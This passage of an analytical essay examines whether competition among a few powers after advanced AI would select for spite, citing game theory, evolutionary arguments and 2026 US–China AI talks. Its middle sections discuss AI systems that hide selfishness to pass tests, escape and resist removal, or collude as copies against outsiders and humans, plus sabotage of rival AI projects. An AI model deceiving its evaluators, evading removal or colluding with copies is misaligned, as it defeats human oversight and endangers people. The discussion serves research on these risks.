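Powell replies to both camps that this concern depends on the constraints states face, in particular whether they can turn their gains into force. If the region in the example is worth only 100, A loses about 4 later and accepts the deal. If B cannot use its gains to strengthen its claim, A accepts any deal that leaves it better off. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's account of the dispute, summarizes a later article in which Powell argues that both sides had mistaken an effect for a cause, because how much states care about relative gains is a result of their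 security environment, for example of whether attack is easier than defence.

The same account adds R. Harrison Wagner's objection that all gains in a dispute over a divisible good are relative, because a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. This is true of the territory itself, but both states also gain by avoiding the losses of a war, and this shared gain makes a settlement possible.

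Foresight is in principle easier to deal with than spite, because A would drop its objection if it could be sure that B would never use its gains against A. But B may be unable to give that assurance. Baliga and Sjöström note that peace treaties are vulnerable to later opportunism when enforcement is weak. The threat of retaliation sustained collusion between the students in the oligopoly experiments, but it is less useful between states if one can eliminate the other, since there may be no later chance to retaliate.

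### More than two states

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that a concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more states. To see why, suppose A now maximizes its relative payoff and the trade deal affects only A and B.

| States | A's gain | Average gain of A's rivals | Change in A's relative payoff |
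|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 | +2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | +6.7 |

Refusing can also hurt A when B has other possible partners. If there are three states and C takes the deal that A turned down, A gains nothing while its rivals gain 20 on average. A's relative payoff then falls by 20, compared with 5 if it had accepted, so A should accept the deal even though B benefits more.

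Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Suppose two states can each give up 1 unit in every round to give the other 3, and each stops helping for good once the other fails to help. If both care only about their own payoffs, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is always at least 33 per cent. If α is 0.5, the chance must be at least 71 per cent, because each state now also values setting its rival back by cheating. Two states that only need to choose the same technical standard have no such temptation. If each gains 2 from a common standard and nothing otherwise, they will agree on one for any α below 1.

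Realists did not accept the result about the number of states. In an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that did not rely on the disputed assumptions. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) later argued that the analysis still depended on two inaccurate assumptions.

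The calculation in the table weights every rival equally. But if competition is mostly local, as in a border dispute, the number of states that can threaten one another matters more than the total number of states. Snidal concedes that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most important, which is also the situation that most favors spite.

### What rivals can still trade

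Two powers can gain from an agreement by avoiding a war, and the same arithmetic applies to other deals. An agent that subtracts a fraction α of its partner's payoff from its own accepts a deal only if it receives at least α/(1 + α) of the total gain. For a relative-payoff maximizer among N agents, this minimum is 1/N, which is half of the gain with two agents, a quarter with four and a tenth with ten.

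As long as α is less than 1 and the two can transfer payoffs freely, they can therefore divide any gain in a way that both prefer to no deal. Wasteful transfers reduce the gain. Suppose B must give up 2 units for every unit that reaches A. The trade deal gives A 10 and B 30, for a total of 40. If α is 0.5, B must give up 5 to give A another 2.5, and the total falls to 37.5. If α is 1, both must end up with the same gain, about 16.7 each, and the total falls to 33.3. If B could not compensate A, A would reject the deal in both cases and the whole 40 would be lost.

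Uncertainty can have the same result. Konrad and Morath (2016) apply the finite-population ESS to a game with incomplete information in which one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Responders reject some offers that would leave them better off than no trade. Proposers may therefore offer more than in the standard equilibrium, but trade is still less likely. Trade can break down even when the responder has no private information.

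Two relative maximizers have a reason to trade if there is a third power to outdo. If two of three powers each gain 2 from a deal and the third gains nothing, the two each improve their relative payoff by 1. The same motive can also lead them to attack the third power together. If each gives up 1 unit to destroy 3 of the third power's, so that it loses 6 in total, each attacker's relative payoff rises by 2.5, compared with 0.5 for a power that attacks alone.

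With no third power, agreements have to benefit both sides nearly equally. Suppose two powers have an α of 0.9, and a treaty to reduce their armies would save each of them 100. Each values the treaty at 10, so both sign. If the treaty would save one power 100 and the other 112, the power saving less would refuse unless it were compensated, and the two would have to agree on how much each was saving. They could more easily trade things that neither counts as part of its position. A power that compares only its territory and weapons with its rival's would share a medical treatment even if the rival had more patients to cure.

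## Would a few long-lived powers undergo selection at all?

The models described so far show which behaviour wins when selection acts on a few competitors. They assume that selection does act, that is, that agents that fall behind repeatedly die, go bankrupt or copy more successful ones. To apply the result to a world after advanced AI, one must also argue that a few powers would control most resources and that those that gained on their rivals would last or spread, so that the world would end up with powers disposed to harm others even at a loss to themselves.

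This argument has four evolutionary premises. The powers must differ in disposition. Their dispositions must persist, or pass to whatever succeeds or imitates them. Their success must depend on those dispositions. And there must be enough rounds of competition for small advantages to add up.

The first three premises correspond to variation, heredity and differential fitness, the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) stress that these conditions are minimal and that populations can meet them to very different degrees. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which places cases on a range from "paradigmatic" to "marginal" by criteria such as how accurately offspring resemble their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics. They count empires and human societies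 among the marginal cases, because these grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce.

### At most N − 1 eliminations

Suppose N powers compete, none of them divides, and no new power arises. There can then be at most N − 1 eliminations, which would leave one power. With five powers, there can be at most four eliminations, whether over a decade or a million years. Smead and Forber's simulations, by contrast, ran for 10,000 generations.

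Evolution in large populations works by accumulation. A variant whose bearers leave twice as many offspring as everyone else can rise from one in a million to half the population in about 20 generations, and later variants can build on it. Eliminating four of five powers can't accumulate changes this way, because it only determines which of the five remains. A power that was spiteful at the start may be the survivor, but if none was, the eliminations won't make the survivor spiteful.

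Elimination is unreliable even as a way of sorting existing dispositions. Suppose one of the five powers is spiteful, and in every round it is half as likely to fall as each of the others. Its chance of being the last survivor is then 41 per cent, about twice the 20 per cent it would have without this advantage, but it is still more likely to disappear than to win. In a population of 1,000 with 200 spiteful members, the same advantage would almost guarantee that spite took over, provided that copies of the survivors replaced the dead.

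Assuming a constant advantage is also too generous, because the threshold in b > (N − 1)c falls as powers disappear. If harm destroys 3 units for each unit given up, as in the earlier examples, it brings an advantage only once three powers are left, with two eliminations remaining. A spiteful power would have to survive the earlier rounds for some other reason, such as a better location or superior technology.

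This is also a problem for the third premise. In a large population, many individuals in different circumstances share a disposition, so those differences tend to average out and reveal the disposition's own effect on success. Among five powers, each disposition may belong to only one power and so be tied to that power's territory, weapons and allies. If the spiteful power wins because it has the most energy, spite prevails too, even though it contributed nothing to the win. Random drift makes a disposition's own effect even harder to distinguish.

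### Losing share without disappearing

Powers can also rise and decline without any of them being eliminated. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways one kind of agent can outcompete another. It can gradually obtain the other's resources until the other dies out, or it can grow faster, so that the other survives, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but holds an ever smaller share of the world's wealth.

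Suppose two powers start out equal in size and grow by 3 and 2 per cent a year. After a century, the faster one holds 73 per cent of their combined resources, and after five centuries it holds 99 per cent. By then the slower one has grown to about 20,000 times its original size, if there is room to. The limit of N − 1 doesn't apply here, because shares can keep shifting for as long as growth continues.

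But growth only changes how much of the world each existing disposition controls, and harming a rival doesn't reliably increase a power's share. A power that spends resources to damage one rival has less to invest, and a third power that stays out of the conflict may outgrow both. Growth favours spite mainly when there is no third power, or when the attacker is large enough to keep much of the benefit.

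Bostrom doubts that slower-growing agents could protect their property from faster-growing ones forever. If they can't, an agent whose share keeps declining is eventually eliminated, which again can happen only N − 1 times.

### Conquest, copying and splitting

If one power conquers another and installs its own institutions and AI systems, its disposition spreads to a larger part of the world. If it keeps the loser's officials and systems in place, part of the loser's disposition may survive inside the victor.

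Conquest is a poor way to select for spite, however. A victor that gains more from the new territory than it lost in the war has raised its absolute payoff. Selection by conquest therefore favours selfish powers, which fight when they gain by it. To select for spite, it would have to favour powers that fight even when they end up worse off.

Selection through copying doesn't require any power to be eliminated. If every power reviewed its rivals' performance once a year and imitated the most successful one, there would be 100 rounds of selection in a century. Konrad and Morath were referring to this kind of imitation when they suggested that governments might acquire spiteful strategies from one another. Having few competitors makes it easier to copy a harmful strategy by mistake. In the oligopoly models, a firm could learn that a harmful expansion had been unprofitable by looking at another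 market where nobody had tried it, but three powers that share one world have no separate case to compare.

Powers that think ahead may still stop copying the leader, as the students in the longer oligopoly experiments did when they stopped copying the largest producer and learned to collude. Powers can also copy what made a rival successful without copying its disposition. Boudry and Friederich note that companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so that lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". If a spiteful power leads because it has the best reactors, its rivals can copy the reactors but not the spite. They can also copy an embargo that worked without coming to want anyone's ruin.

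Splitting into successors comes closest to biological reproduction. A federation that breaks up, or a civilization that founds distant colonies, leaves several successors that resemble it but differ slightly from one another. Selection can then act on these differences, with no fixed limit on the number of rounds.

But splitting also increases the number of competitors. If each of three powers breaks into four, there are 12, and harming a single rival is advantageous only if the rival loses more than 11 times as much as the attacker, instead of more than twice as much. So splitting would give selection enough rounds, but it would also remove the small number of competitors that made harm advantageous. The exceptions are if each successor competes mostly with a few neighbours, or if successors of the same power continue to act together.

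### Replacing leaders and systems inside a power

Turnover is fastest inside a power. A state that changes its leader every five years has 20 changes a century, and a power that replaces its main AI system every six months has 200. These replacements can transform a power's goals without changing the number of powers.

What they select for depends on the test a leader or system has to pass. In the opening example, an agent kept more by holding back but gained a lead by harming its rival. A power would keep the restrained system if it judged its AI systems by what it ends up with, and the harmful one if it judged them by its lead over the rival. When there are only two powers, each may be tempted to watch the gap between them, but neither has to use it as its test.

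Candidates for the same position also compete with each other. Two ministers who both want to lead the government are in a population of two, and each may gain by ruining the other. This could fill a government with people who are good at sabotaging domestic rivals, but damaging a foreign power helps a minister only if the people who choose the leader reward it.

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published the best-known argument about selection among AI systems. As Boudry and Friederich present it, he first argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, because there will be several of them, some will do better than others, and developers will keep and copy features of the successful ones. He then argues that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and that the altruism that does evolve tends to depend on kinship or returned favours, so advanced AI systems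 would have little reason to extend it to humans. He adds that economic and military competition would push companies and governments to hand over more decisions to the most effective systems available, even if these were deceptive and weakly constrained.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, inherit their temperament and differ in how many offspring they leave. Yet people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so many breeds became meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development so far to domestication because people decide which systems to build, release and discard. Like Hendrycks, they fear what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves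 and competing for resources without supervision.

Competition between breeders doesn't necessarily undo domestication. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become safer, partly because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and partly because regulators set standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has so many uses and its developers understand so little of how it works. They reply that breeders were successful for centuries without knowing anything about genes.

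A system clever enough to understand the test might hide its selfishness to pass. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness and deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them. This answer is sound for natural selection, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a system becoming deceptive in some other way.

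This debate is about selfishness, not spite. Hendrycks's selfish systems would harm others when this helped them survive or spread, which in a large population seldom requires accepting a loss themselves. People could, however, deliberately produce spite through domestication. Boudry and Friederich point out that people bred some dogs to fight, and that a military might select AI systems for lethality. A power preoccupied with its lead could likewise select systems whose only concern is that lead. The powers themselves have no breeder outside their competition to remove the aggressive ones.

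### Evolving AI systems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that "evolvable" AI is a danger in its own right. Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises by itself. Their examples of ecosystem settings include Tierra, a digital environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and arms races evolved there without human direction.

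Müller and his co-authors think that some current methods are moving towards ecosystems. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to write new versions of coding agents, tests them and keeps an archive from which it picks the next parent. Boudry replies that this method is still breeding, because its designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have successors.

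They also disagree about openly available models, which many people can copy and modify. Müller and his co-authors think the evolution of these models is closer to ecology, because some users select for virality or offensive capability even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry compares these users to the many farmers who bred crops without any central plan. He argues that the users' differing aims make it less likely that all systems will evolve in the same direction.

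If a self-reproducing system escaped, attempts to remove it would favour the versions hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this argument but expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, rather than a final victory for the escaped systems. That comparison is reassuring only if defenders can keep up. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage.

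In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators to apply. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover both the model and the system of agents around it.

Escaped systems would probably be numerous, and they would have the variation and many generations that a handful of powers lack. But each would have too many competitors to benefit from harming one of them if doing so also harmed itself. Such spite could be beneficial if competition were local, for instance if three programs shared one computer and the survivors divided up whatever a victim had been using.

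### Copies that favour one another

A system with many copies can have few real competitors, even in a large population. Suppose 1,000 equally strong agents compete for the same resources, and 500 of them are copies of one system. If a copy harms other agents at random, it must destroy more than 999 units of their resources for each unit it gives up to increase the copies' combined share. If it harms only agents that aren't copies, it must destroy more than one unit for each unit it gives up.

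Copies with a combined share s face the threshold given earlier for a single power with that share, b > (1/s − 1)c. If they hold a tenth of all resources, they must destroy more than nine units of outsiders' resources for each unit they give up. The number of copies makes no difference, so a million small copies that together hold half of all resources have as much to gain from harming outsiders as one system that holds half.

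A copy that sacrificed itself to destroy outsiders would resemble the bursting bacteria described earlier. Even biologists could call that evolutionary spite, since the copies would share code as the bacteria share genes.

Such a strategy requires copies to recognize each other and to care about their joint share. Identical copies have little reason to quarrel over which of them makes a sacrifice, because they all run the same program. But copies that learn from different experiences may come to want different things. A copy that left the sacrifices to the others would then do better than they did, and selection could begin among the copies.

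Copies of the same AI system may also end up on different sides. If three rival powers all relied on one system whose copies cared about one another, the copies would have no reason to help one power ruin another. The outsiders would then be other AI systems and possibly the human populations of all three powers.

### Powers that keep their aims

An AI system could preserve its aims far better than a dynasty or a political party can. Bostrom expects advanced technology to make copying errors negligible, because error-correcting codes can correct them and a digital mind could compare each copy with the original before running it.

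Exact copying satisfies the premise that dispositions persist, but it creates no new ones. If every power starts with the same aims, selection has no differences to act on. If their aims differ, selection can only favor some of the existing aims over others. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they multiply without mutating.

Suppose three powers each try to maximize their own payoff minus a fraction of their rivals' payoffs. The fractions are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and each power makes its aims permanent. Competition may change how much each controls, or eliminate one or two of them, but as long as they coexist they will bargain with the fractions they started with. None will move to 1, even if that is the stable value in theory once only two are left, and the most spiteful won't drop to 0 if spite turns out to be a disadvantage.

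Such permanence is often called value lock-in. It makes the powers' initial dispositions matter much more than later selection between them. A power's spite would then most likely come from its founders, from the training of its AI systems, or from conflicts before its aims became fixed.

Bostrom doubts that preventing copying errors would be enough to keep aims fixed. New dispositions can also come from learning, enhancing a mind, combining parts of different minds or exposure to new ideas. Ruling all of these out might require a static society that bans experiments and reorganization, which a power with capable rivals could hardly risk. He adds that prevention would come too late if the original population already included agents that want to multiply, because they would spread without any mutation.

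Even if aims drift, a few powers produce little variation. If each of five powers has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of acquiring a new disposition, one would appear about every 200 years. A million bacteria with the same chance per generation would produce about 1,000 new variants each generation. So having few competitors, which makes harm advantageous, also makes a harmful disposition less likely to arise.

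Foresight could change behaviour much faster than selection. Bostrom notes that powers that expect to lose a competition might give up their less competitive activities before anyone overtakes them. Many AI researchers expect individual AI systems to behave similarly, since survival and resources help with almost any goal. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that this reasoning, known as instrumental convergence, rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are connected. Those assumptions matter less for a power that can already plan and wants something its rivals could take.

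A power of this kind might harm its rivals for as long as it felt threatened, without changing its aims. Unlike a spiteful power, it would have a reason to stop once it was safe. Boudry and Friederich think that highly intelligent systems would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. But a system that could rewrite its aims and prove that it had done so might make itself spiteful to win concessions like the one in the game of chicken, where an agent visibly willing to crash made its self-interested rival swerve.

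### One authority in place of rivals

Bostrom mainly worries that competition might favour agents that do nothing but work, or that aren't even conscious, over agents whose lives are worth living. A power could tax or restrict the first kind within its own borders, but it would be less productive than rivals that didn't, so selection would reappear among the powers. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution.

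Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a widely shared moral code that ensures its own enforcement, so a singleton need not be a dictatorship. It could subsidize the ways of life it wanted to preserve and tax the ones that threatened them, instead of banning every agent it disapproved of. Bostrom adds in *What is a Singleton?* that it could prevent a wasteful race to colonize space.

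Bostrom's claim that only a singleton would be enough depends on how strongly selection acts on powers. If each power can defend its territory and keep its aims, its rivals can outgrow it but not replace it, so a small peaceful power could remain peaceful indefinitely. Bostrom would still regard being outgrown as a disaster, because the rivals would take most of the resources that nobody yet owns.

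Bostrom's argument also applies less directly to spite than to leisure. A power whose citizens spend half their time on music loses output whatever its rivals do, but a power that refrains from costly harm saves resources and falls behind only if the harm would have given it an advantage. Among ten equal powers, the peaceful ones may well outgrow a single spiteful one even if no authority restrains it. With only two powers, restraint can be a disadvantage, and then the argument applies to spite too.

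Elimination also leads to a singleton, since one power is left after N − 1 eliminations. Bostrom considers a war in which agents can commit verifiably and permanently to an alliance. Members of the winning alliance could be secure for good, including some whose way of life would have made them uncompetitive on their own. He argues that the powers could reach the same result with fewer resources and less risk by creating a singleton without the war.

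Powers that care about their absolute payoff have good reason to prefer an agreement to a war. Two powers that care only about their lead may not, because a war in which both lose the same amount leaves the lead unchanged. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before powers come to care only about their lead, and much harder once both have made that preference permanent.

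## Would rivals after advanced AI compete for shares of a fixed total?

Selection can favor powers that accept losses to harm their rivals only if one power's gain threatens another's survival or influence, and if powers can hurt each other without losing more than they can bear. Advanced AI might make everyone so much richer that the first condition no longer holds, but that depends on whether growth increases the things they compete for.

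Suppose two powers each produce 100 units and will divide a disputed region in proportion to their strength, which equals their output. If one gives up 1 per cent of its output to destroy 3 per cent of the other's, its share of the region rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent.

| Output of each power | Value of the region | Cost of the attack | Extra territory gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 1 | 2 |
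| 1,000 | 400 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 10 | 20 |

If output grows tenfold and the region keeps its value, the attack is no longer worthwhile, because each power now gets most of its wealth from its own production. If the region also becomes ten times as valuable, the attack is as worthwhile as before. Growth therefore favours peace only when it increases what a power can have without outdoing its rival.

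This holds for powers that maximize their absolute payoff, but a power that maximizes its relative payoff attacks in all three cases. And if the stronger power can eliminate the weaker one, growth that keeps their ratio the same does not change the danger.

### What growth cannot multiply

*Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, discusses how groups with different values might share the cosmos. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that some of what people want is positional, such as having more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. If two powers each want to have the most, growth can't satisfy both.

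Other wants differ in how easily they are satisfied. A power that has little use for more than ten star systems leaves the rest to others, while one that values the thousandth as much as the first always wants more. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect great wealth to shift spending towards wants that are never satisfied, because it satisfies the others early on. Those wants may be altruistic, but they may also be selfish, such as a desire to collect galaxies. Billionaires today own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. This is weak evidence about a much richer world, but it doesn't suggest that wealth makes people generous.

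Two powers that both want as many galaxies as possible have little to trade, but they still have a reason to avoid a war that would destroy some of those galaxies. Wanting as much as possible makes a power harder to bargain with, but it is not the same as wanting others to have less.

### Growing faster than everyone else

When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their shares stay the same. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI and robots could do all work. Output could then buy more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as an economy got larger. (The essay notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.) In its simplest model, an economy that starts at Y₀ reaches

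Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

after t years, where k sets the pace. The table applies this to two economies that start at 60 and 40, with k chosen so that the larger one would become infinite after 100 years. No real economy could do that, so the model can only describe the years before growth meets physical limits.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
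| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy nearly triples and ends up with 2 per cent of the total. Growth of this kind makes it more valuable to harm a rival early. Suppose two powers start with 50 each, and one gives up 1 to destroy 3 of the other's. The attacker then leads by only 49 to 47, but by the time it has grown a hundredfold, it holds 84 per cent of their combined output. If that growth takes 99 years, the attacker reaches that size only two years later than it would have without the attack.

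In the model, each country grows on its own. Forethought points out that countries which trade grow as a bloc, so a country could outgrow the rest only if it started with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

Countries that are behind can also copy the leading country's technology, which is easier than inventing it. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to block many profitable sales abroad. Forethought says this would lower the country's output but raise its share of future world output. The leading country would be giving up some of its own payoff to reduce its rivals' by more. It might still be acting out of self-interest if it expected dominance to make up for the loss later.

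Forethought's essay predicts a good deal of copying by default. AI labour is most productive when combined with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States, and competing American AI companies would be eager to sell to them. A reader's reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets would leak much less once AI systems did the research and no human knew the details. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. RAND describes the same disagreement, contrasting economists' usual expectation that early leads erode with the possibility that advanced AI would let a leader entrench itself. Harming a rival would bring only a few years' advantage if leads erode, but it could decide who controls most of the world's resources if they last.

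### First claims in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nobody yet owns most of the resources that a power might one day use. Forethought describes two ways of claiming them. If countries claim space in proportion to their economies, claiming doesn't change their shares, but it makes a temporary lead permanent. A country that produces 90 per cent of world output when it makes its claims keeps 90 per cent of the solar system even after the others catch up technologically. If the first to arrive can take nearly everything, a country needs only a small lead to do so.

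Harming a rival brings a much larger gain if the first to arrive takes everything than if powers claim in proportion to their size. Suppose two powers would both be ready to settle the solar system in 20 years, and one can set its rival back by two years but would delay itself by one. The attack turns an even chance into a certain win under the first rule, but changes their shares only slightly under the second. Under both rules, the reward for harm disappears once the claims are settled, as long as owners can defend what they hold.

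Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a longer race, between the stars. Colonists land at an "oasis" (such as a star with usable planets), build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Hanson assumes that whoever arrives first owns the oasis, because he thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

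Suppose a colony has the resources to launch either 1,000 fast seeds, one of which survives the journey, or slower seeds, ten of which survive. The slower seeds would found ten times as many colonies if the fast one didn't get there first. Hanson shows that at the very front of the expansion, an average of just one seed per colony survives. If more than one survived, some descendants could send faster seeds, fewer of which would survive, and pull ahead to become the new front.

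Selection in this model is strong, but it doesn't favour spite. A colony that spent resources attacking another would fall behind, and all the other colonies would benefit. Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonists use up resources that others might have wanted, but only because this makes them faster.

The result requires colonists whose values differ, colonies free to act on those values, and enough time for selection to work. *Space races* questions the last condition, since selection would have few generations to act on if ships travelled very long distances instead of hopping from star to star. Hanson (2008) also wrote that behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. An agreement on who may settle where could prevent the race if the ships kept to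 it after leaving, which would be easier if their aims were fixed in advance.

### Attack, defence and distance

Distance increases an attacker's losses relative to the damage it does. Between two equal civilizations, an attack improves the attacker's share only if the victim loses more than the attacker does. If one unit of strength in 20 survives the journey and then destroys 3 units, the attacker destroys only 0.15 units for each unit it sends. A third of the units it sends would have to arrive for it to break even.

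Fast projectiles might change this. A one-tonne object travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 3 billion tonnes of TNT. It could devastate a civilization that lived on one planet, but a civilization spread over thousands of star systems would lose little from any one hit. An attacker 1,000 light years away would also wait at least 2,000 years to learn whether it had succeeded, and the victim could spread further in the meantime.

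An article in Nautilus uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonizing space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the same author, calls this view largely flawed. The arithmetic above suggests that any such danger would be greatest early on, while settlements are few and close together.

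On Earth, attackers may already have the advantage over those defending AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists ways a state could disable a rival's AI project. Insiders could tamper with its training data, hackers could quietly degrade its training, and missiles could destroy its data centres. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it wouldn't keep out spies or hackers.

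Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate to follow, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would not try to monopolize the most advanced AI because they would expect their rivals to sabotage the project. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, through which the superpowers kept themselves vulnerable to each other's missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, in which the threat of sabotage might be enough to make countries police themselves.

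Sabotage of this kind is a means to security. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, states try to preserve their relative power because they have to protect themselves, not because they want dominance. But a spiteful power would also need an easy means of sabotage, and deterrence works less well against a power that maximizes its relative position, because retaliation that only evens the losses leaves that position no worse than before the attack.

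Deterrence also depends on states knowing who attacked them. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. But they note that training results are hard to predict, which makes many cyberattacks deniable. A saboteur that can pass off its work as a software fault has little reason to fear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services, which would at least reduce the number of attacks made by mistake.

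### Agreements and threats

Rivals can stop competing for a fixed total if they agree on how to divide it and can trust the agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent systems could make "iron-clad contracts" possible and find bargains that people would miss. Two powers could then divide the solar system before either reached it.

Binding promises can also make threats more credible. In one example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. Alice need not be spiteful to do this, but Bob loses whether or not he gives in. The writers doubt that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would be stable. Binding contracts could therefore remove the reason to fight over territory but still allow extortion.

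The United States and China have begun to negotiate about AI, with modest results so far. Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that in September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before a summit in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share good practices for testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

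After the summit, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the talks included this. The understanding also lets each side build systems as powerful as it likes and gives neither a way to check on the other.

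Channels of communication can also fail when states most need them. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended a hotline with the US in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and that defence officials from both countries have since held the first meeting of a working group on crises, in early November.

### Five possible worlds

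The table compares five situations that might follow advanced AI. The last column shows how much pressure each creates to harm others in ways that leave the attacker worse off too.

| | Number and shares | Ability to harm | Replacement | Scope for agreement | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three AI-armed states | Few, large | High if sabotage stays cheap | Rare | Talks, without verified limits | Strong |
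| A few AI companies or systems | Few, large within one industry | Limited by law | Fast | Contracts and courts | Weak |
| One dominant order | One | No outside rival to harm | Only from within | Its own laws | Absent |
| Distant civilizations | Few neighbours | Low | Very slow | Hard to enforce | Weak |
| Many AI successors | Many, small | Varies | Fast | Depends on common rules | Absent unless they form blocs |

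**Two or three AI-armed states.** A power with share s of the total increases its share by harming rivals if the damage to them exceeds 1/s − 1 times its own loss. The United States has a quarter of the world's economic output. If output measured strength, it would have to destroy more than 3 units of its rivals' output for each unit it gave up. If its share were 70 per cent, it would have to destroy just over 0.43 units.

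Strength in AI may be more concentrated than output. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, and it was ordering few while it developed its own. Bessent represents one of the two competitors, and chips are only one ingredient of AI, so his estimate is weak evidence of exact shares. The United States was also tightening its restrictions, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes a new rule against Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips and servers. Such restrictions cost American companies sales, but Bessent presents the US lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so the restrictions could come from fear as easily as from a wish to see China do worse.

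Retaliation makes harming a rival less attractive, but it deters large powers less than small ones. In a hypothetical world with 1,000 units of strength, an attacker loses 1 unit with each act of sabotage and the victim loses 10, and the victim can strike back on the same terms. The table shows how likely retaliation must be before sabotage lowers the attacker's expected share.

| Attacker's share of all strength | Chance of retaliation needed |
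|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 35% | 46% |
| 45% | 78% |
| 50% | 100% |

A state with a fifth of all strength loses share by attacking if there is a moderate chance of retaliation. A state with half of all strength gains share if there is any doubt that the victim will retaliate, and a state with more than half gains share even if retaliation is certain. The attacker's absolute strength falls in every case.

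The pressure toward spite is strong if a lead in AI can turn into lasting control over other states. If rivals can copy the leading state within a few years, sabotage achieves little and the pressure is weak. States rarely disappear, so selection among them would act slowly, if at all. The pressure would work mainly through leaders who foresee the danger.

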